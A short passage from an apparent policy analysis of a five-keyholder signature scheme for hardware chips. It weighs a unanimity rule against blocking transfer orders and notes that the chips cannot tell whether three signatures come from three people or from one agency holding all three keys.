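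On the earlier figures, a rule that keys may move only if all five keyholders agree would raise the chance of blocking the transfer order from 6 to 67 percent. It would also block about 41 percent of proper transfers, which might be bearable, since they would be rare and could usually wait. But the chips can't enforce the rule. If three keyholders ignore it and hand over their keys, the agency can unlock any job that needs three signatures. The chips could count operations and require a fourth signature for very large jobs, but they could not detect whether three valid signatures came from three people or from one agency that held all three keys.
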